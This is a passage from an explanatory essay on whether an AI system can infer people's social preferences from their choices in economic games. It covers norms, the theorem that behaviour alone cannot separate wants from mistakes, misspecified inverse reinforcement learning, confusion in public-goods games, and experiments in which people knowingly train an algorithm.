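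In the private version, 54% of dictators still gave something. The average gift was $1.79, compared with $2.67 in the ordinary version, but this difference could be due to chance. So the experiment does not show that people give only for appearances. Of the 43 dictators who had planned to give something in the ordinary game, 17 left and gave nothing, which shows that some givers would rather not have been asked. The size of the planned gift was almost unrelated to whether they left, so an algorithm could not have used their first choice to predict who would leave.

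People also avoid such situations outside the laboratory. Vu and Molho cite field experiments in which shoppers avoided an entrance where they could see fundraisers, and householders asked charity collectors not to disturb them. In another experiment, people recycled fewer bottles when the machine let them donate the deposit.

### Following a norm instead of a preference

People may have a sense of what is appropriate in a given situation and be willing to pay to act accordingly, which would explain most of these results. List interprets his results this way, following an argument he and Steven Levitt made the same year. In the ordinary game, an authority figure hands a student money and asks whether they would like to share it, so giving nothing looks bad. When taking is possible, the student can give nothing and still feel they have behaved decently.

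A simple formula illustrates how much this could matter. Suppose Anna doesn't care about Ben's payoff at all, and her utility is

own payoff + 4 × appropriateness

where appropriateness runs from −1 to 1. Suppose also that an equal split of 10 euros rates 0.9 and that keeping everything rates −0.8. The equal split then scores 5 + 3.6 = 8.6, while keeping everything scores 10 − 3.2 = 6.8, so Anna gives Ben half. Now let her take 1 euro from Ben as well, which rates −0.9, and suppose that this raises the rating of keeping everything to −0.2. Taking scores 11 − 3.6 = 7.4, keeping everything scores 10 − 0.8 = 9.2, and Anna gives nothing. An algorithm with only the two-weight formula would conclude that her β was above 0.5 in the first game and below 0.5 in the second, although nothing about Anna has changed.

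Dana and colleagues suggest a formula of the same kind for their own experiment:

utility = 10 − gift − a × (distance between the gift and what the receiver expects)

Here a is the dictator's sensitivity to the receiver's expectations. Suppose she thinks the receiver expects 5 dollars. If a is above 1, she gives 5. If it is lower, she gives nothing and has a utility of 10 − 5a. Leaving gives her a utility of 9, because a receiver who doesn't know about the game expects nothing. So she will leave if a is above 0.2, whether or not she had planned to give. This explains why some people who had kept all 10 dollars were also willing to pay to leave. But the formula has no term for the receiver's welfare, so it can't explain why 54% gave in the private version. To explain both results, a model needs to include concern for both payoffs and expectations.

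One can explain any choice by supposing that a norm favoured it, so researchers have to measure norms separately from choices. Krupka and Weber (2013) did this by describing a dictator's possible actions to people who were not playing and asking them how socially appropriate each action was. Raters earned money if their answer matched the most common answer in their group, which gave them a reason to report the shared view instead of their own opinion.

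One comparison was between the ordinary game, in which the dictator starts with 10 dollars, and a game in which both players start with 5 and the dictator can give or take. Both games allow the same final divisions, but raters thought it was worse to take the receiver's 5 dollars than to keep the original 10. When other people played the two games, they split the money equally more often in the game with taking, and the ratings helped to explain the difference.

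The two games change different things, so this result need not contradict List's finding that a taking option reduces giving. List left the dictator with more money than the receiver and added the option to take, which made giving nothing look better by comparison. In Krupka and Weber's second game, the receiver already owned half of the money.

Shared norms are only part of the explanation, however. Vu and Molho cite recent evidence that people's personal norms, meaning their own moral standards, predict altruism both in private and in public, whereas social norms predict it only in public. An AI system that learned only the shared view might therefore predict what tenants do at a residents' meeting better than what they do alone. (An algorithm that records people's choices may itself count as an audience.)

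### Changing people's choices by example

People's concerns may also change, though so far we have assumed that only the setting does. In one experiment, 200 people played the ultimatum game as receivers, who could reject offers of 10 to 90 cents out of a dollar. They then decided on behalf of another receiver, and after each decision they learned what that person would have preferred. For half of the participants, this "Teacher" mostly wanted to reject offers that were too low. For the other half, the Teacher also wanted to reject offers that were too generous. The researchers had set the Teacher's preferences in advance.

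When participants decided for themselves again afterwards, both groups rejected low offers more often than at the start. Those whose Teacher had objected to generous offers also rejected offers of 70 and 90 cents more often, and rated them as less fair. The other group did not reject these offers more often, and rated them as fairer than before. A model in which participants gradually inferred the Teacher's envy and guilt predicted their decisions during learning better than models in which they learned the value of accepting or rejecting each kind of offer, so they did not seem to memorise a separate response to each offer.

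It is less clear that their own social preferences had changed. A participant who rejects 90 cents leaves both players with nothing, when the participant could have had 90 cents and the other player 10. In the two-weight formula, rejecting is the better choice only if 90 − 80β is negative, which requires a β above 1.125, a value that Fehr and Schmidt ruled out. It seems more likely that participants had learned that rejecting a generous offer was reasonable. The last round also came after the lesson in the same task, so we do not know how long the effect lasts.

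Either way, an estimate of someone's weights can go out of date. If the housing association's software published its divisions of the budget, tenants might come to see those divisions as normal, and the next round of games would partly measure the software's influence.

### Do the games predict behaviour elsewhere?

Levitt and List argue, as List presents it, that behaviour depends on the situation as well as on the person's preferences. In laboratories, students all over the world have sent anonymous gifts of cash to strangers, but people rarely do this anywhere else. List does not conclude that people are selfish outside the laboratory. Someone who meets an old lady trying to cross the street will probably help her, because the situation makes her seem like their responsibility. He argues that researchers need a theory of how situations differ before they can apply results from one to another.

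The most direct test is to compare how the same people behave in games and in other situations. In a 2019 study, Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez compared people's choices in several games with their behavior in field situations and their own reports of past behavior. Choices in the games explained both poorly. Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez also reviewed earlier comparisons of this kind and found that fewer than half of the reported associations were statistically significant.

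Some studies have found that behaviour in games is related to behaviour outside them. Franzen and Pointner had people play dictator games and later sent them letters containing money that appeared to have reached them by mistake. People who had given something in the game returned the letter more often than people who had given nothing, whether it arrived four to five weeks or two years after the game. Benz and Meier found a moderate correlation between what students donated in an experiment and what they donated to university funds each semester. Both tests involved money and someone the participant could not see, so they resemble a dictator game more closely than carrying a neighbour's shopping does.

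The observed correlation can also be weaker than the true one, because a single act of helping depends on many chance factors, such as whether the person is in a hurry. Suppose the true correlation between people's generosity in the game and in daily life is 0.5. If stable differences between people account for 60% of the variation in game scores but only 20% of the variation in a single act, the observed correlation will be 0.5 × √(0.6 × 0.2), or about 0.17. Averaging ten acts per person would raise it to about 0.33. Some of the weak correlations may therefore reflect poor measures of everyday behaviour.

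But this doesn't help a system that has to predict a single act. If game scores and behaviour both follow bell curves, a correlation of 0.17 means that the more generous of two people in the game will also be the more helpful one about 55% of the time, which is only slightly better than the housing association would do by tossing a coin.

### The price of including the setting

Supporters of estimation can reply that these experiments refute only formulas that leave out the setting. Researchers could add a term for appropriateness, or let α and β depend on who earned the money. The returned letters and, within the same games, Bruhin and colleagues' three types also suggest that some differences between people are stable. If a change of setting made everyone less generous by a similar amount, the order of people from most to least generous would stay the same, and an algorithm would only have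 to learn the size of the shift.

The evidence for such a uniform shift is weak. In the 20-country experiment, people who were more prone to guilt were more generous in every version, but their generosity also fell more when the receiver's payoffs were hidden. Vu and Molho describe another experiment in which people with a prosocial value orientation were the most likely to go along with a preset option, even when it was the selfish one. In both cases, the people who would score as most generous in a game were also those whose behaviour depended most on the setting.

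Without a uniform shift, the amount of data needed grows quickly with the number of features. For example, games can differ in whether the dictator can take money, whether the dictator earned it, whether the receiver earned it, whether the receiver knows about the game, and whether the dictator sees the consequences. These five yes-or-no features combine into 32 settings. With two weights and a noise scale for each setting, describing one person takes 96 numbers instead of three. At 39 games per setting, as many as Bruhin and colleagues used for one, the person would make 1,248 choices, which would take nearly three hours at eight seconds each.

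Researchers can save most of this effort by assuming that each feature shifts α and β by the same amount whatever the other features are. They then need 13 numbers for each person, six for each weight and one for noise. But this assumption may well be false. For instance, whether the receiver knows about the game probably matters less to a dictator who earned the money and feels entitled to keep it.

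A model with a norm term needs less data from the person making the choices, because it has only four parameters to estimate for them: α, β, a weight on appropriateness and a noise scale. Other people can rate how appropriate each action is. With 11 possible actions in each of the 32 settings, there would be 352 actions to rate, which researchers could divide among many raters. But the researchers have to assume that the person sees the norm as the raters do and cares about it equally in every setting. They also have to collect the ratings before they look at the choices, or they could adjust the norm to fit them.

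Both approaches work only for features someone has thought of. Before Dana and colleagues let dictators opt out of the game, a researcher could have recorded thousands of ordinary dictator games without learning that many givers would have preferred not to play. A longer list of features also leaves more settings for which the system has no data on people's choices.

The housing association could avoid much of this problem by observing choices that resemble the ones it has to make. It could ask tenants to divide repairs instead of cash, tell them that the money comes from rent, show them how each division would affect the other building, and let the neighbours know that the tenants were making these choices. It would learn little about how tenants share a windfall, but it doesn't need to know that because it has no windfalls to divide.

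## Can choices alone separate what people want from their mistakes and habits?

Suppose the housing association follows this advice, and its software learns to predict every choice Anna will ever make about repairs. Those predictions still don't establish what she wants. If she keeps choosing repairs for her own building, she may be selfish, or she may misread the form every time. To tell these apart, the software needs an assumption about how Anna's wishes lead to her choices, and it can't get that assumption from her choices alone.

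### Any behaviour fits any preference

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, state the problem as a theorem. They explain a person's behaviour with a reward, which represents what the person wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into choices and includes the person's biases, habits and slips. A reward and a planner explain the behaviour if the planner, given that reward, produces exactly what the person does.

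According to the theorem, for any behaviour and any reward, there is a planner that produces that behaviour when given that reward. One such planner ignores the reward and always produces the behaviour, which proves the theorem. Observing Anna therefore cannot rule out any reward unless we restrict the planners she might have.

Suppose Anna keeps all 10 euros every time she plays. At least three explanations fit:

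| Explanation | What Anna wants | How she chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish and competent | As much money as possible for herself | Takes the best option by her own standard |
| Generous and always wrong | As much money as possible for Ben | Takes the worst option by her own standard |
| Indifferent, with a habit | Nothing in particular | Keeps whatever she is handed |

More varied games separate altruism from a dislike of inequality, but they help much less in separating what people want from their mistakes and habits. If Anna chooses between (3, 3) and (4, 5), a selfish Anna takes (4, 5), while a generous Anna who always chooses wrongly takes (3, 3), because it is worse for Ben. A choice of (4, 5) would therefore rule out this generous Anna, but not an Anna who wants as little money as possible for herself and always takes the option she likes least. She makes the same choices as the selfish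 Anna in every possible game. A choice of (4, 5) also wouldn't rule out a generous Anna with a habit of taking the larger payoff for herself.

The same ambiguity exists in the logit rule. If we reverse the signs of every utility and the noise scale, all the probabilities stay the same. Researchers avoid this by requiring the noise scale to be positive, which means that people choose what they want more often than not. This is a reasonable assumption about people, but it is not a finding. This assumption affects how we interpret results. Some of Stanley and colleagues' students put negative weights on their own payoff. With a positive noise scale, these weights mean that the students wanted fewer points, but they may instead have misread which payoff was theirs.

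More data would not help decide between such explanations. In Bayesian updating, two explanations that give every choice the same probability keep the odds they started with, so odds of 99 to 1 are still 99 to 1 after a thousand games. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a post about the theorem, compares this to two physical theories that make identical predictions. Their relative odds make no practical difference to a physicist, who can use either theory. But the odds matter to the housing association, because it wants to act on the explanation. Giving Anna what she wants means repairing her building first if she is selfish and competent, but Ben's first if she is generous and always wrong.

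Without any assumption about Anna, the software could only hedge. If it splits the repairs equally, it loses half of the most it could lose, and any other split risks a larger loss. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a similar general result that, whatever a system does, there is some reward for which its loss is at least half of the largest possible loss.

### Why the simplest explanation isn't the right one

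Armstrong and Mindermann argue that it doesn't help to dismiss some of these explanations as contrived and prefer the simplest one. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the reward and the planner.

Any explanation of Anna's behaviour must contain enough information to reproduce it, so an explanation written as a program can't be much shorter than the shortest program that reproduces what she does. The explanation "she wants nothing and does this out of habit" adds only a few characters to that program, so it is about as short as an explanation can be. Reversing both the reward and the planner adds only two minus signs and predicts the same behaviour, so we can't use simplicity to distinguish what Anna wants from its exact opposite either.

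Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the explanation we would accept for a real person is longer than these. In one well-known experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. An explanation in terms of habit only has to reproduce what people paid, while one that treats the effect as a bias must also include what each person would have paid without it. The conjecture doesn't apply to everyone, since the program for a perfectly selfish and competent Anna is very short, but even then the reversed explanation is almost equally short.

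The argument also depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the sensible explanation takes one character, but they would have to know that explanation first. Armstrong and Mindermann consider other measures, such as counting the program's running time or requiring the reward and the planner to be about equally complicated, and find that similar constructions defeat them.

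None of this suggests that Anna is trying to lose money. People interpret one another's behaviour all the time and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions" about which wants are likely and what counts as roughly sensible behaviour, and that they can't have learned these from observation alone. An AI system needs such assumptions too, so the practical questions are which ones to build in and how much harm results if they are slightly wrong.

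### When the model is slightly wrong

Most researchers assume that people choose what they want, apart from some noise. This rules out the possibility that Anna is always wrong. But a model that makes this assumption can still be misspecified, because it may leave out a motive or habit, or describe the noise incorrectly.

Suppose Anna is selfish, with a β of 0 and a noise scale of 1, but tends to pick whichever option is on the left, as if being on the left were worth 2 euros. She chooses between (8, 2) on the right and (6, 6) on the left. With the bonus, both options score 8, so she picks the generous one half the time. An algorithm that doesn't account for the habit would estimate her β as 1/3, the value that would make her indifferent between the two payoffs without the bonus. More choices of this kind would only narrow the estimate around the wrong value.

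If the researchers swap the sides at random, Anna picks the generous option about 26% of the time, and the estimate falls to 0.16. The estimate is correct only if the formula also has a term for the side. So an algorithm can learn a habit from choices if someone has thought of the habit and varied the games to test for it. A habit of keeping whatever one is handed is harder to learn, because in the ordinary dictator game it always leads to the same choices as selfishness.

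A wrong model of noise can do as much harm. Suppose a selfish Anna doesn't look at the screen in a fifth of her choices and picks at random, so she chooses the generous option 10% of the time whatever the stakes. The logit rule implies that mistakes are rarer when they cost more. With a noise scale of 1, the algorithm would estimate β as −0.05 from choices between (10, 4) and (8, 6), but as 0.45 from choices between (100, 40) and (80, 60). Under the logit rule, a selfish person would almost never give up 20 euros by mistake, so the algorithm attributes Anna's generous choices to concern for Ben, the only other explanation its formula allows. Estimating the noise scale doesn't solve this, because no single value produces the same rate of mistakes at both stakes.

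In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) worked out exactly how far behaviour can depart from the standard models before an algorithm draws wrong conclusions about the reward. They covered perfect choice, logit noise (which computer scientists also call Boltzmann rationality) and the maximum entropy method used in the onion-soup experiment. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) measured how large the errors can become and concluded that even a very slightly wrong model of behaviour can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward.

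"Large" here needs a definition. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) objects to comparing rewards by the distance between their numbers, because rewards with similar numbers can be very different and rewards with very different numbers can be similar. In the ordinary dictator game, for example, someone with a β of 0.49 should keep all 10 euros, while someone with a β of 0.51 should give away 5. Multiplying all utilities by ten, however, changes the numbers but not how the person ranks the options.

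The same article cites earlier work showing that a mistake about which options a person had can be catastrophic in some cases. If Anna wrongly believed that she had to pass at least 3 euros, passing 3 was the most selfish choice she thought she had. An algorithm that assumes she knew she could keep everything will interpret her choice as generosity.

These results show what can go wrong but not how often it does. They also allow for almost any reward, whereas the two-weight formula has only two numbers that an error can distort. That limits the damage if the formula is nearly right. If it isn't, the error has to show up in α, β or the noise scale because the model has no other parameters.

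### When confusion looks like kindness

The best evidence that such errors happen in practice comes from the public-goods game. In the usual version, four players each receive 20 units and decide how many to put into a common pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot by 1.6 and divides it equally among the four. A player who contributes one unit gets 0.4 back, losing 0.6, while the other three gain 1.2 between them. So a selfish player earns most by contributing nothing, whatever the others do.

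Most people contribute something, and many contribute more when others do. Researchers usually take this as evidence of a concern for fairness. Burton-Chellew, El Mouden and West tested this interpretation in 2016 by having people play with computers, which gain nothing from anyone's generosity. According to Oxford University's *New experiments challenge economic game assumptions*, people behaved the same way with computers as with people, and many seemed to think generosity would earn them money.

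That study had only 72 participants. *The Strategy Method Risks Conflating Confusion with a Social Preference* (2022) repeated the test with 845, each of whom played once with people and once with computers. Participants stated in advance how much they would contribute for every possible average contribution by the others. On average, they gave 6.8 of their 20 units when playing with people and 6.0 with computers. Most (83%) gave something to computers, and only 7% matched people's contributions and gave computers nothing, as a fair-minded person who understood the game should.

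An algorithm that assumed these contributions reflect what people want would wrongly infer that 83% of people value a computer program's earnings at least half as much as their own. If noise and inequality play no part, giving up 0.6 so that others gain 1.2 is worthwhile only for someone who values the others' money at least that much.

Subtracting the 6.0 units from the 6.8 leaves 0.8, which could understate how much people care about others, because someone can be both kind and confused. If Anna wrongly believes that matching the others makes her richer, she will already do so for selfish reasons, and her kindness may add nothing further.

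Burton-Chellew and Guérin (2022), in *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation in public-goods games*, also tested people's understanding directly. They asked 616 participants whether a player who wants to earn as much as possible should take the others' contributions into account. Only 25% correctly answered no. Of the rest, 86% had paid computers at the start of the experiment. But so had 69% of those who answered correctly, so confusion of this kind can't be the whole explanation. (Some may have worked out the answer only during the experiment.)

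Other researchers dispute how much confusion explains. Wang and colleagues made participants answer a quiz correctly before playing, and found that at most 4% misunderstood the game. Participants also gave more to other people than to computers. In another experiment, telling participants which choice would earn them the most did not significantly change how much they contributed. But Strømland, Koppel and colleagues (2024) point out in *Confusion remains an important issue in public goods game experiments* that 74% of Wang and colleagues' participants got the 2016 question wrong. Fosgaard and Wengström (2024) add in *Insufficient evidence to conclude that confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior* that Wang and colleagues had no comparison group with a shorter quiz, and that their participants still gave substantial amounts to computers.

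Another possible explanation is that people cooperate out of habit, even when nobody benefits. *The Strategy Method Risks Conflating Confusion with a Social Preference* notes that this still leaves the usual interpretation in doubt, because the same habit could operate in a one-off game with strangers.

### How much of this applies to dictator games

The dictator game is much simpler. Anna can see that every euro she passes leaves her with one euro less, so she is very unlikely to think that giving will make her richer. That seems to be the main misunderstanding in the public-goods game. *The Strategy Method Risks Conflating Confusion with a Social Preference* explicitly does not claim that confusion explains behaviour in other economic games.

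One problem that does carry over is that in many earlier games, any mistake automatically counts as cooperation, according to an abstract reproduced in Cognition and Culture's *A deflationary approach to economic games*. This also happens in the ordinary dictator game. A selfish person should give nothing, and nobody can give less than that, so any mistake looks like generosity. Choices between two pairs of payoffs are better here because researchers can include some in which a mistake would look like spite.

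We can roughly check whether mistakes could explain the gifts. Suppose all dictators are selfish, but some give a random whole number of euros from 0 to 10. To reach Engel's average gift of 28%, 56% of them would have to choose at random. About 5% of all dictators would then split the money equally and 49% would keep everything, whereas in Engel's data 17% split it equally and 36% kept everything. Confused people might prefer an equal split because it looks safe, but this would not explain why Andreoni and Miller's students chose so consistently and gave more when giving was cheaper.

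So confusion probably accounts for a small part of the giving in dictator games. Habit could account for more, since people can make consistent choices out of habit. The housing association could test for this by letting tenants divide money when there is no recipient, with whatever they give up going back to the association. If a tenant gave up 3 euros in this test and also gave 3 euros to a neighbour, the gift would be little evidence of how much they value the neighbour's repairs.

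### What else could settle the question

Researchers have to make some assumptions about human error, but they can choose modest ones. If Anna chooses between 10 and 8 euros for herself, with nobody else affected, almost everyone would agree that taking 8 is a slip. If she takes the smaller amount one time in ten, and does the same with 100 and 80 euros, the software can treat her slips as independent of the stakes when it estimates β. Researchers have to assume that they already know what people want in such games, and that slips are equally common when another person is involved.

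Researchers could also build known human weaknesses into their models of how people choose. Future of Life Institute's *Inferring Human Values* describes a project by Owain Evans to infer preferences from the choices of people who plan badly, procrastinate and act on impulse. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Tan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) objects that a list of biases includes only the ones researchers know about. A system could instead learn people's biases along with their preferences, but the theorem applies again if there are no limits on what those biases might be.

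As a limit, Tan and colleagues favour assuming that people make reasonable use of their limited time and attention. On this assumption, a tenant with eight seconds to decide may look only at their own payoff, but would look more at the neighbour's if they had more time. This gives the software a reason to treat certain hurried choices as errors. Researchers can test whether extra time has this effect, but they can't tell from choices alone that the slower decision is the one the tenant really wants.

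Another approach is to examine how someone reached a decision. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player with a very strong hand who calls her opponent's bet. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by losing, and have judged from his confidence that his hand is even better. If she were a program, we could read her code to find out which, but with a person we would have to know what the signals in the brain mean. An easier method for dictator games is to record which payoffs Anna looks at. If she never looks at Ben's, her choice probably isn't a considered judgement about how much he should get, though she may have looked away on purpose.

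Researchers can also ask people about their motives. When Burton-Chellew and Guérin asked 568 of their participants what had motivated them when playing with people, 54% chose making as much money as possible and 28% chose avoiding unequal outcomes. Answers can reveal a motive or a misunderstanding of the rules when the choice itself fits several explanations. But learning from answers requires assuming that people know their own motives and report them honestly, and Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that even the order of the questions changes what people say about their values. The disagreement over whether 4% or 74% were confused also shows how much answers depend on the wording of the questions.

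If two of Anna's choices conflict, the software could show her both and ask which she stands by. Her answer would add her own judgement about which choice was the mistake. Some evidence suggests that time to think corrects errors. Burton-Chellew and Guérin had one group play nine rounds without feedback, and afterwards its members gave computers 1.75 units less than before, perhaps because they had reread the instructions. In *Cooperation in public good games* (2018), time pressure reduced contributions only among people whose contributions were clearly cooperative rather than confused. These results suggest that thinking reduces accidental giving and supports deliberate giving, although they come from different experiments.

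When people revise a choice, they aren't always correcting a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a study in which people changed their minds about what was rational after hearing an argument for one side. If the software explains the conflict to Anna, its explanation may influence her answer. The association could present arguments for both choices, in different orders, and ask again some weeks later. It would still have to assume that her later opinion counts for more than her earlier one.

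In active teaching, Anna knows that the software is learning from her and picks examples to help it. If her β is 0.4, she might tell it that she would pay 60 cents to give Ben a euro, but not 75 cents. Taken literally, these two examples place her β between 0.375 and 0.43, whereas the three noisy choices in the earlier example could hardly distinguish 0.4 from 0.8. Because Anna wants to be understood, the software can also learn from which examples she picked. But it has to assume that she is a competent teacher, and that she is demonstrating what she wants rather than what she thinks a good person would do.

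## Do people choose differently when they know an algorithm is learning from them?

If Anna knows that the software learns from her ordinary choices, she may use them to teach it, even if nobody asks her to. Passing 3 euros to Ben also makes the software more likely to divide other sums generously later. She might give more to set a good example, or less because she thinks her example hardly counts. Either way, estimates of α and β from her choices would reflect her views about the software, not just the value she puts on Ben's money.

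Klockmann and colleagues ran two experiments in which they trained a random forest on people's choices in dictator games. Participants always knew that an algorithm was learning from them. The researchers varied whom the algorithm would decide for and how much of its training data came from each person.

### An algorithm makes the 31st choice

Students in Frankfurt took part online in the summer of 2020. Everyone first earned 1,200 points, worth 12 euros, by searching grids of zeros and ones for a given sequence, so both members of each pair had worked equally for the money. One member of each pair then became the dictator and made 30 choices between two pairs of payoffs, in games modelled on those of Bruhin and colleagues. In 18 of these games, one option paid the dictator more and the other paid the receiver more. For example, the dictator could choose between (940, 150) and (800, 510).

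The random forest then made a 31st choice, in a new game, by predicting what the dictator would have chosen. Its ten trees used the four payoffs, plus the sum and difference of the payoffs in each option. The pair received the payoffs from one of the dictator's own choices, drawn at random, and from the forest's choice. The one prediction therefore counted as much as the 30 choices together, which gave dictators a good reason to think about what the forest would learn.

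In the simplest version, the forest learns from one dictator and then decides for the same pair. Here the two-weight formula predicts that dictators will choose as they would without a forest. If the forest copies them, each choice counts twice for both players, and doubling all the payoffs doesn't change which option scores higher.

### When the algorithm also decides for a future pair

The first experiment had 161 dictators in five groups. In one group, the forest decided only for the current pair. In a second, the dictator's choices also supplied half the training data for a forest that would decide for another pair in a later session. In a third, the current pair also received half of what the later pair earned from the forest's choice, with the dictator getting half of the later dictator's payoff. The other two groups had a 50% chance of switching roles for a payment that depended on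 the forest.

| What the forest's choices determine | Dictators | Selfish choices in conflict games | α | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current pair's payoffs | 34 | 66% | 0.08 | 0.39 |
| Also a future pair's payoffs | 34 | 68% | 0.07 | 0.34 |
| Also a future pair's payoffs and an extra payment to the current pair | 30 | 73% | −0.04 | 0.34 |
| The same, but roles may switch for the extra payment | 31 | 48% | 0.25 | 0.51 |
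| Current pair's payoffs, but roles may switch | 32 | 58% | 0.12 | 0.49 |

(A note in the working paper swaps the descriptions of α and β, but its formula makes clear that α is the weight when behind.)

Telling dictators that their choices would affect a future pair made no significant difference. Neither did letting them profit from that pair's payoffs, as long as they kept the dictator's role. When they might instead get the receiver's share of the extra payment, selfish choices in conflict games fell from 73% to 48%. Klockmann and colleagues conclude in the journal version that affecting future participants made people more generous only when they risked being harmed themselves.

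The lack of a difference in the second group is weak evidence that people don't care about those affected later. Mentioning a future pair could plausibly have caused anything from 10 percentage points fewer selfish choices to 15 points more, based on the published averages and standard errors. Klockmann and colleagues planned for about 30 dictators per group to detect a difference of about 7 points across all 30 games. That calculation seems to have assumed that dictators in the same group differ only by chance. They differed about twice as much as that, so the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 11 points or more.

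### How much of this is self-interest?

A selfish dictator who might switch roles has a reason to care about the receiver's payoff. If the forest decides only for the current pair, the dictator gets their own amount from the choice that counts directly, and has an even chance of getting the dictator's or the receiver's amount from the forest's choice. The expected payoff gives three-quarters of the weight to the dictator's amount and one-quarter to the receiver's, so a selfish dictator should act as if α and β were both 0.25.

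Only the extra payment from a future pair involves a possible switch, and that payment is smaller. The receiver's amount makes up 10% of the total, so a selfish dictator should act as if both weights were 0.1. This dictator would still choose the selfish option in 15 of the 18 conflict games, or 83%, compared with the 48% that Klockmann and colleagues observed.

Most dictators were not purely selfish to begin with, so a fairer test adds this self-interest to the concern for others that people show when roles are fixed. Consider a dictator who is ahead. If the roles switch, they will be behind and put a weight of 1 − α on their own payoff, which is now the receiver's amount. With the extra payment, the predicted weight when ahead is therefore

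new β = 0.9 × β + 0.1 × (1 − α)

For the weight when behind, α and β trade places in this formula. When only the current pair is involved, 0.75 and 0.25 replace 0.9 and 0.1. Starting from the estimates for the matching groups with fixed roles gives these predictions:

| | α predicted | α observed | β predicted | β observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current pair, roles may switch | 0.21 | 0.12 | 0.53 | 0.49 |
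| Extra payment, roles may switch | 0.03 | 0.25 | 0.41 | 0.51 |

Self-interest predicts a larger change than the one observed in the first row, and a smaller change than the one observed in the second. The gap for α is unlikely to be chance (p is about 0.002), but the gap for β could be. So self-interest could explain why dictators became more generous towards poorer receivers, but it doesn't explain why they became so much more generous towards receivers who already had more than they did.

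Klockmann and colleagues compare the result to John Rawls's veil of ignorance, a thought experiment in which people choose the rules of a society without knowing what position they will have in it. Uncertainty about their own place may have led dictators to consider the situation more impartially. They also spent longer on each choice, averaging 13.9 seconds compared with 9.9 when roles were fixed. The researchers mention another explanation, that people overestimated the risk of ending up with the smaller amount. Participants had to pass a quiz on whose payoffs might switch, but it didn't cover how much money was at stake, so some may have guarded against a much larger loss than was possible.

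The evidence that the future pair mattered in addition to the possible switch is weaker. The α of 0.25 was twice that of the group whose roles might switch for the current pair only, even though the dictators in that group had more to gain from generosity. But after correcting for the number of comparisons, this difference was significant only at the 10% level, and under stricter corrections it was not significant. The drop in selfish choices from 73% to 48% remained significant under every correction.

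### One teacher among a hundred

Most AI systems learn from many people, so no one person's choices make much difference. Klockmann, von Schenk and Villeval (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence, Ethics, and Diffused Pivotality*, varied each dictator's "pivotality", or how far the outcome depended on that person's choices. In one group, the forest learned from the dictator and 99 earlier dictators, so each supplied 1% of the data. In another, it learned from the dictator and one earlier dictator, and the forest's choice affected both dictators' pairs.

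| Whose choices trained the forest | Dictators | Selfish choices in conflict games | α | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The dictator's alone | 34 | 66% | 0.08 | 0.39 |
| The dictator's and 99 others' | 29 | 80% | −0.05 | 0.25 |
| The dictator's and one other's | 34 | 80% | −0.05 | 0.25 |
| The dictator's alone, but deciding for another pair | 30 | 69% | 0.05 | 0.38 |

Dictators who shared the training with others made more selfish choices than those who trained the forest alone. Their average β of 0.25 means they would pay about 33 cents to give a poorer person one more euro, compared with 65 cents for those who trained alone. In the choice between (940, 150) and (800, 510), the generous option scores higher if β is above 0.28. An algorithm using these averages would therefore predict the selfish option for people who had shared the training and the generous option for those who had trained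 alone.

When dictators supply a smaller share of the data, their choices also have less effect on their own later payoff. The last group in the table was meant to separate this financial effect from a loss of responsibility. These dictators could not influence their own payment from the forest, but were entirely responsible for what another pair received. They chose much like dictators who trained a forest for themselves, so Klockmann and colleagues conclude that people who supplied less of the data behaved more selfishly because they felt less responsible.

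The two groups' similarity would be poor evidence by itself, because with so few dictators the true difference could again be anywhere between about −10 and +15 points. A better comparison is between the dictators who trained a forest for another pair and those who supplied 1% of the data. Neither group could noticeably affect its own payment from the forest, but the second chose the selfish option 12 points more often (p ≈ 0.04, calculated from the published standard errors). If we combine the two groups that trained a forest alone and the two that shared the training, the averages are 67% and 80%, with a p-value of about 0.001. This is fairly strong evidence, although we chose the grouping after seeing the results.

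The true effect may well be smaller. About half of the participants in the groups that shared the training studied economics, compared with a third in the group that trained a forest alone, and economics students chose more selfishly. Over all 30 games, sharing the data with 99 others raised selfish choices by 8.9 points, but by only 6.5 after adjusting for students' subjects, gender, age and number of semesters. For sharing with one other person, the same adjustment reduced the increase from 7.0 to 5.9 points. Both adjusted differences were significant only at the 10% level. The researchers had data from 61 dictators who shared the training with one other person, but analysed only the 34 who took part in the same period as the other groups. This makes the groups easier to compare, but it would be useful to know whether the result holds for all 61.

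Both experiments also use the same 34 dictators who trained a forest alone for their own pair. If they happened to be unusually generous, sharing the training would look more harmful than it is. Dictators who trained a forest for another pair gave similar results, which makes this less likely.

In the version published in the *European Economic Review*, *Artificial intelligence, distributional fairness, and pivotality* (2025), Klockmann, von Schenk and Villeval again attribute the change to diffused responsibility. RePEc, a database of economics research, lists only one work that cites the paper, and it is about how Italian households use generative AI. There may be replications that the database doesn't cover, but for now the result rests mainly on one set of students.

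### Is half the responsibility as little as one percent?

People who supplied half of the data and people who supplied 1% both chose the selfish option 80% of the time. If selfishness rose in proportion to lost influence, the people who supplied half would have chosen it about 73% of the time. Perhaps having just one other contributor is enough of an excuse to choose selfishly. But in groups of this size, the difference between 73% and 80% could also be chance.

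These dictators also had a second pair to consider, because the forest's choice gave the earlier dictator and receiver an extra payment. Klockmann and colleagues expected this to matter little, since dictators in the first experiment had not reacted when a future pair was affected. That evidence is weak, so this experiment may not separate the effect of sharing responsibility from the effect of being responsible for more people.

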